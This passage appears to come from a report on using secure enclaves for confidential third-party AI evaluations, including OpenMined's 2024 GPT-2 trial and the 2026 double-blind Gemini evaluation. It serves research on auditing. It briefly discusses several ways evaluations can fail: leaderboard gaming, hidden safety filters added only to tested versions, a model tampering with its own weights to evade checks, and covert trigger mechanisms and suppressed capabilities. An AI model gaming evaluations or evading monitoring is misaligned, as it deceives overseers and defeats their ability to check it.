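This protects one customer from a cloud provider, but the two parties to an evaluation also need protection from each other. Trask, Messing and colleagues explain the extra step with the millionaires' problem, a puzzle that the computer scientist Andrew Yao introduced in 1982. Two millionaires want to find out who is richer without revealing their bank balances.

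With an enclave, one of them can start a short open-source program that accepts one number from each, announces which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Both read the program and check the attestation themselves before sending their balances over encrypted connections, so neither has to trust the other. The one who started the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power over it.

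They do have to read the program carefully. If it kept answering questions, one millionaire could enter invented balances to narrow down the other's real one. Each answer would halve the remaining range, so 30 answers would be enough to find any whole-dollar balance up to about a billion dollars. This could happen even if the enclave worked perfectly, so both parties must agree on what the program may reveal as well as on what it computes.

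In an AI evaluation, a model and a set of test questions replace the bank balances, and a score replaces the comparison. The main complication, which OpenMined left for later, is that the code may also contain trade secrets, so one party may not want the other to read it.

### The 2024 trial

OpenMined tried the arrangement in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes this as the first practical test they knew of that used NVIDIA's H100 enclave for an AI evaluation between two organisations. The H100 was the first graphics processor (GPU) to support this kind of protection. GPUs are the chips that run most large AI models.

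The test used a public model and public data, so neither side risked a real secret. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a dataset of biology questions and answers, stood in for the institute's confidential tests.

Anthropic and the institute each ran a PySyft server on their own computers, and each loaded its "secret" asset along with a mock version. The enclave ran separately on Microsoft's Azure cloud, on a machine that combined an AMD processor with an H100. The evaluation then went as follows:

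1. A researcher examined the mock model and mock questions and wrote the evaluation code in Python.
2. The researcher submitted the code with policies that set out which assets it could use, who would receive the result, and under what conditions it could run.
3. Both organisations reviewed the code and policies. They could also check the enclave's attestation and consult a shared log of everything done in the project.
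4. After both had signed their approval, their servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave through encrypted channels.
5. The enclave ran the code, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

This gave the evaluator more power than the researchers at LinkedIn had, because LinkedIn alone decided what would run on its server. In the enclave test, each side had a veto and neither controlled the machine holding both secrets. Anthropic could still read the institute's code, as Beers and Toner point out, and the researcher could see the model's full architecture.

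The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the assets, running the code and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues regard the computing delay as an ordinary engineering problem and consider the half-hour of human negotiation the more important finding.

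Beers and Toner instead write that running the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and dataset were in the enclave. Neither account explains the difference.

The 28 minutes are probably a poor guide to how long a real evaluation would take to approve, because a company's security staff would examine code for a valuable unreleased model much more closely than code for GPT-2. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues also planned to judge the method by how long each organisation needed to get permission to take part, but they give no figure for this. They also don't report GPT-2's score, which would have meant little with five questions. The trial tested the narrow question of whether two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out, and they did.

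Their own list of unfinished work is long:

- Large models need many GPUs, so someone has to work out how to schedule jobs across a cluster of enclaves, track their progress and divide the cost.
- The timing of messages between those GPUs could reveal proprietary information about the model, even if the messages themselves are encrypted. This type of leak is called a side channel.
- Enclaves need to become more efficient, with better protocols for moving data into them securely.
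- Participants found the technical detail overwhelming and wanted something like the lock icon that browsers show for a secure website.
- Evaluators need a way to propose tests without seeing the model's architecture.
- Researchers have yet to try the approach in other areas, such as computer vision and reinforcement learning.

Beers and Toner nevertheless write that the foundational research challenges "have already been addressed" and that scaling up is mainly engineering, which seems too optimistic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues themselves list side channels between GPUs among the problems researchers must still investigate, and a company would have good reason to wait for the results before putting its best model into a cluster of enclaves.

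### The remaining trust assumptions

An enclave reduces the number of people its users must trust, but some remain. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists the attacks that its technology does and does not prevent. It should stop an administrator from reading an enclave's memory or taking unencrypted weights from a disk, but it cannot make up for faulty or malicious software inside the enclave. The main dependencies are these:

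| Who | What the users rely on them for |
|---|---|
| Chip manufacturers | Keeping the keys secret, certifying only genuine chips and supplying sound firmware |
| Whoever checks the attestation | Rejecting an enclave whose software does not match |
| Authors of the software inside | Leaving no flaw or hidden feature that leaks data |
| Cloud provider | Keeping the machine running, since it can always switch the enclave off |
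| The other party | Supplying the real model or the real questions |

The last row matters particularly in an audit because attestation can confirm that the agreed code ran, but cannot by itself show that the weights Anthropic loaded were those of the model its customers use.

In the 2024 trial, Microsoft had two of these roles, supplying the cloud and running one of the two attestation services. NVIDIA ran the other. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues note that anyone could run such a service, but users would then have to trust whoever ran it.

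Trask, Messing and colleagues say the central assumption is that a cloud provider could break an enclave's guarantees only by colluding with its manufacturer. However, according to Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*, academic researchers had found by October 2025 that enclaves from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel are vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the machine. A provider with that access might therefore be able to break the guarantees without the manufacturer's help.

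This is partly because manufacturers have favoured speed over resistance to physical attack, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, so users must also trust the cloud provider to protect the hardware. NVIDIA likewise excludes physical attacks from the threats its technology protects against. Trask, Messing and colleagues nevertheless write that a provider who inspected the memory could not recover the data. That may be true if the provider only reads the memory chips, but it does not cover every physical attack.

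Who hosts the enclave therefore matters more than OpenMined first suggested. A company that hosts the test of its own model physically controls the machine that decrypts the evaluator's questions. The evaluator has to trust the company not to tamper with the hardware, or insist on a host that is independent of both parties. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues wrote in 2024 that either party could host the enclave on its own cloud, because nobody needed to trust the host.

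## Double-blind evaluation of a commercial model, 2026

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind, OpenMined and three partners announced a test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. They call it a double-blind evaluation because the evaluator never sees the model weights and the model's owner never sees the test questions. Two outside organisations tested Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in turn: the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

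Google already had ways to protect outside evaluators' prompts, including contracts and "zero-logging" protocols, under which a company's servers keep no record of the prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). In the joint technical report, Trask, Messing and colleagues object that such arrangements can fail by accident. They cite earlier research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models.

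Secret questions do not prevent every kind of cheating. The technical report also cites a company that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best result. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* identifies the company as Meta. A company could do the same with double-blind tests, unless the evaluator disclosed every run.

### What each party did

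| Organisation | Part in the evaluations |
|---|---|
| Google | Supplied the model, the code that runs it and the cloud machine |
| MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation | Supplied unused prompts from AILuminate, its safety benchmark |
| AVERI | Ran the AILuminate test and graded the answers |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Ran a second test with its own prompts, which tried to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context |
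| OpenMined | Supplied PySyft, which handled the submission, approval and running of code |

AVERI drew its prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had processed. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. MLCommons had obtained them from suppliers under non-disclosure agreements and did not share them widely, even with the working groups that wrote the benchmark's definitions of a violation.

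The AILuminate test ran on a single Google Cloud machine with one NVIDIA H100 GPU. Intel's TDX technology encrypted the machine's main memory, and the H100 has its own enclave. Google's usual server program ran the model and communicated with the rest of the software through a channel inside the machine, not over a network.

AILuminate normally uses specially trained models to grade answers, but in this evaluation AVERI's staff graded them. The answers left the enclave encrypted, and only AVERI could decrypt them, so Google saw neither the questions nor its model's answers.

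Nobody published a safety score or other results showing how Gemini performed. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The technical report does not give the number of prompts and describes the Singapore test in only a sentence or two.

A score would have had limited meaning. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that AILuminate tests systems with single artificial prompts rather than sustained conversations, and that a good grade means only that a system seems no riskier than a set of reference models.

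The partners' claim to a world first is fairly narrow. MLCommons had already used Google's enclaves to evaluate encrypted medical imaging models, as Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge. What was new was combining a closed benchmark with what they call a "frontier-class" proprietary model. That label is generous, since Google had described Flash-Lite as the fastest and cheapest model in its 2.5 family, and it had been on general release for 13 months. But its weights were a real commercial secret, unlike those of GPT-2, the public model OpenMined used in its 2024 trial.

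### Approving code with hidden parts

In the 2024 trial, each organisation could read all the code before approving it. Google could not accept that for Gemini, because its inference code, which uses the model's weights to answer a prompt, contains trade secrets. An evaluator's grading code may contain secrets too. But if AVERI approved code without reading it, that code might copy the questions to an outside server.

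The technical report's solution relies on secret programs being made of steps that are not secret. A language model's code mostly multiplies matrices, adds numbers and applies a few standard functions, all available in public libraries such as PyTorch. The secret is which steps the program takes and in what order. Google can therefore hide the parts of the code that would reveal this, while an OpenMined program called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed allow-list. No function on the list can send data out of the enclave or write it somewhere from which something else would send it. The evaluator reads the rest of the code and gets confirmation that the hidden parts passed the check.

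These examples illustrate how the rule would work for a model owner's code:

| What the hidden code tries to do | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two matrices | Allowed | The answer stays in the enclave's memory |
| Open a network connection | Blocked | It could send the questions to the owner |
| Write to a disk outside the enclave | Blocked | The owner could read the disk |
| Call a function from the owner's private library | Blocked | The evaluator cannot check what the function does |

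The list of functions allowed in an evaluator's hidden code needs to be stricter, because code that could both read the model's weights and choose what went into the results could leak the weights a few at a time using only ordinary arithmetic. Trask, Messing and colleagues therefore want the evaluator's list to exclude functions that leak the owner's intellectual property, but they do not explain how to identify such functions.

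The allow-list also protects only confidentiality. A company could add a hidden safety filter, built entirely from permitted functions, to the version being tested but not to the one its customers use. The questions would stay secret, but the tested model would look safer than the real product. An evaluator could check for this by sending some harmless, non-secret prompts to both versions and comparing the answers, but this would miss a filter that acted only on dangerous prompts.

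The full procedure has seven steps:

1. The model's owner gathers the weights and inference code, the evaluator gathers the questions and evaluation code, and they confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them starts an enclave running PySyft and pays for it.
3. Each party checks the enclave's attestation.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each can upload a mock model or mock test for the other to practise on. With a standard interface they can skip this.
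5. Each uploads its private assets and its code, hiding the secret parts of the code.
6. Each reviews the other's code, along with the confirmation from syft-restrict, and approves it or refuses.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one or both of them, as they agreed beforehand.

In 2024 the model and questions entered the enclave only after both sides had approved the code. In the new procedure they enter at step 5, so each party relies on PySyft to keep them untouched until step 7. The technical report again finds that legal agreements and code review are a bigger obstacle than computing time, but does not state how long they took.

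### Where AVERI still had to trust Google

The pilot fell short of this design in three ways, all of which Trask, Messing and colleagues admit:

- **Uninspected code.** Gemini depends on Google's private versions of some operations. Replacing them with public ones was too much engineering for this project, so "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- **Builds that outsiders cannot reproduce.** The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But each build also needs a private signing key, so nobody else can rebuild the system and check that they get the same hash.
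- **Google's role in attestation.** Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. In the intended design, each party does its own checking and needs no central service.

All three weaken AVERI's protection but not Google's. Google owned the model, wrote the code that AVERI could not inspect, built the operating system, vouched for the attestation and ran the data centre. AVERI's questions were therefore safe only if Google's components worked as Google described. The weights stayed in Google's cloud throughout. An independent cloud provider could take over some of these roles, but Google would then have to send its weights to another company's machines.

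Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This claim is much more convincing for accidental leaks than for deliberate cheating by Google, which the pilot could not rule out. In an ordinary test, the questions pass through systems that may log them, while a leak from this enclave would probably have taken deliberate effort. Accidental contamination is a large part of the problem the partners wanted to solve, so the pilot was a real improvement on a promise not to keep logs.

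The security company CENSUS reached a similar conclusion about Google Cloud's A3 machines, the type used in the pilot. It found that the basic isolation and attestation worked as intended, but that some firmware had no public source code and that relying on vendor-run services meant trusting more parties.

The technical report is less convincing about tests of very capable models. It speculates that if a model tampered with its own weights or the software around it, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt at once. But the report also says that the enclave measures software as it loads, so a later change in memory would not alter that measurement. Catching such a change would require another check while the model runs.

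### Authors and money

Nearly everything known about the pilot comes from its participants. The technical report has 30 authors, all from the five organisations involved, and 15 of them list Google as an affiliation. Trask, the first author, founded OpenMined, whose software stood between the two sides of the evaluation, but he also lists an affiliation with Google, which was one of those sides. William Isaac, who co-wrote Google DeepMind's announcement, also co-wrote the 2020 paper on structured transparency, and OpenMined names Google among its early funders. These ties don't show that anything went wrong, but a future evaluator with a lot at stake should want someone unconnected with Google or OpenMined to examine syft-restrict.

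AVERI's executive director, Miles Brundage, formerly led policy research at OpenAI. According to MINT Research, when someone asked on X whether Google DeepMind had paid for the audit, he replied that "AVERI didn't take any compensation for this work". AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but it accepts credits for using their models, including from Google DeepMind.

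Audits will not stay free if they become routine. Brundage has suggested that companies could pay into a common fund, or pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. He cites financial auditing as a warning of what happens when auditors come to depend on the companies they check. AVERI does not plan to act as an auditor itself. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that runs pilots to get auditing started.

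### Larger models and deeper tests

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fit on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such GPUs just to hold its weights. The technical report gives encrypted clusters of machines as the next goal.

The evaluation was also limited because AVERI's staff had only black-box access and could not see the model's internals. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper proposing enclaves for testing a model's internals, lists three things that black-box tests cannot reliably detect: capabilities the model suppresses, covert mechanisms, and dangerous knowledge its developer failed to remove. For example, a model may refuse every question about making a toxin while the knowledge remains in its weights, where an unusual prompt or a little retraining could recover it. A covert mechanism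 might respond only to one phrase, which a tester would have to guess.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) therefore argues that outside evaluators need to examine the inside of a model. Alejandro Tlaie Boria later studied how to do this in enclaves while at Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. His design lets an evaluator record a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), alter them to see how the answer changes, and trace which parts of the model handle which inputs.

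This kind of access needs strict limits on what leaves the enclave, because activations can reveal weights. Suppose one layer of a model multiplies its input *x* by a secret matrix *W* to produce *y* = *Wx*, and *x* contains 5,000 numbers. An evaluator who records 5,000 independent inputs and the matching outputs can solve for every number in *W*. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes putting a standard interface between the evaluator and the model and controlling how much data gets out. The paper describes the enclaves as ready for use, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

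Pour Demain measured how much the enclave slows a model down by running GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs with and without the enclave's protection. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report the results for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves. They also give a second set of timings, apparently from a different model.

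| How the model ran | Extra time in the enclave, GLM-5.1 | Extra time, second set | Seconds without and with the enclave, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | 6.7% | 11.1% | 0.445 and 0.494 |
| Instructions sent one at a time | not given | 33.1% | 1.589 and 2.114 |
| With a tool that reads activations | 33.4% | 38.3% | 1.567 and 2.168 |

The difference comes from the link between the computer's main processor and the GPU. Calculations inside the GPU run at nearly full speed in an enclave, but everything that crosses the link must be encrypted. Producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes hundreds of instructions. Normally the software records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single command, so little crosses the link. The tool, vllm-lens from the UK AI Security Institute, attaches Python code that copies out the activations at each layer. Replaying a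 recording would skip that code, so the software has to send the instructions one by one, encrypting each. The middle row of the table confirms this, since sending instructions one by one produced most of the slowdown even without the tool.

These percentages leave out the largest slowdown, which comes from the tool rather than the enclave. In the second set of timings, using the tool without an enclave raised the time from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds. Adding the enclave raised it to 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long as unprotected inference without the tool. An audit can probably tolerate that, because no customers are waiting for the answers. McCann-Sayles and Verma also expect that a better tool could slow down only the layers under study and keep running the rest from recordings.

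OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026), an event announcement, gives the performance loss for the 744-billion-parameter model as 5–7%. This is accurate for ordinary inference on these chips but may not hold for newer ones. Phala, another enclave company, measured losses of 13–25% on NVIDIA's later B300. The B300 computes much faster, but the encrypted link has not sped up as much, so encryption takes a larger share of the total time.

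### Audit rules in Illinois and Europe

AVERI's idea of an audit covers companies' safety and security practices as well as model tests. Its founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which Brundage wrote with 47 co-authors, defines four levels of assurance and argues that the higher ones require more than access to a model. Auditors may also need "outside-the-box" access to source code, training data and the results of internal tests.

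An enclave can show that a particular program ran on particular data, but not whether engineers follow the company's safety rules or what managers did when a test went badly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for giving evaluators access to a developer's live internal systems, which most outside evaluations have lacked.

When AVERI launched in January 2026, Fortune (2026) noted that nobody was forcing AI companies to undergo such evaluations or to follow a set standard in reporting them. Illinois changed part of this on 6 July, when its governor signed SB 315. From 2028, the law requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. California and New York already require large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but the law firm Latham & Watkins points out that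 neither requires an audit. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

According to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), the audit checks whether a company has complied with the law and with its own safety framework. An auditor could do much of this with documents and interviews, and the audit is easier to pass if the company's framework promises little. Double-blind tests fit better with a separate clause requiring the framework to describe how outsiders assess catastrophic risks. The law also leaves the choice of auditor to the company, whereas Brundage's idea is that companies should pay for auditors without choosing them.

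Europe's rules address access to models more directly. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) finds that evaluators often still get only black-box access. It recommends full access to a model's internals when the model's release depends on the result, or when privacy tools make that access safe. The European Commission plans to set criteria for independent evaluators by 2027, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

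OpenMined and Pour Demain want Europe to try enclaves first. They scheduled an event in Brussels for 16 November 2026 to present the Gemini evaluation, Pour Demain's measurements and a proposal for a European pilot, with three Commission officials on the panel. *A Blueprint for a Secure EU AI Audit Ecosystem* sets out a similar path, from voluntary pilots to compulsory audits once the pilots have shown that the method works. Tlaie Boria, who made Pour Demain's measurements, had by then left to lead OpenMined's work on AI audits, and OpenMined would benefit from the pilot.

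OpenMined's other current aim is attribution-based control, which would let data owners decide which of an AI system's outputs their data may support, instead of losing all say once a developer has trained on it. OpenMined argues in the title of an article on the idea that this could unlock "a Million Times More Data for AI", on the theory that owners would share far more if they kept control.
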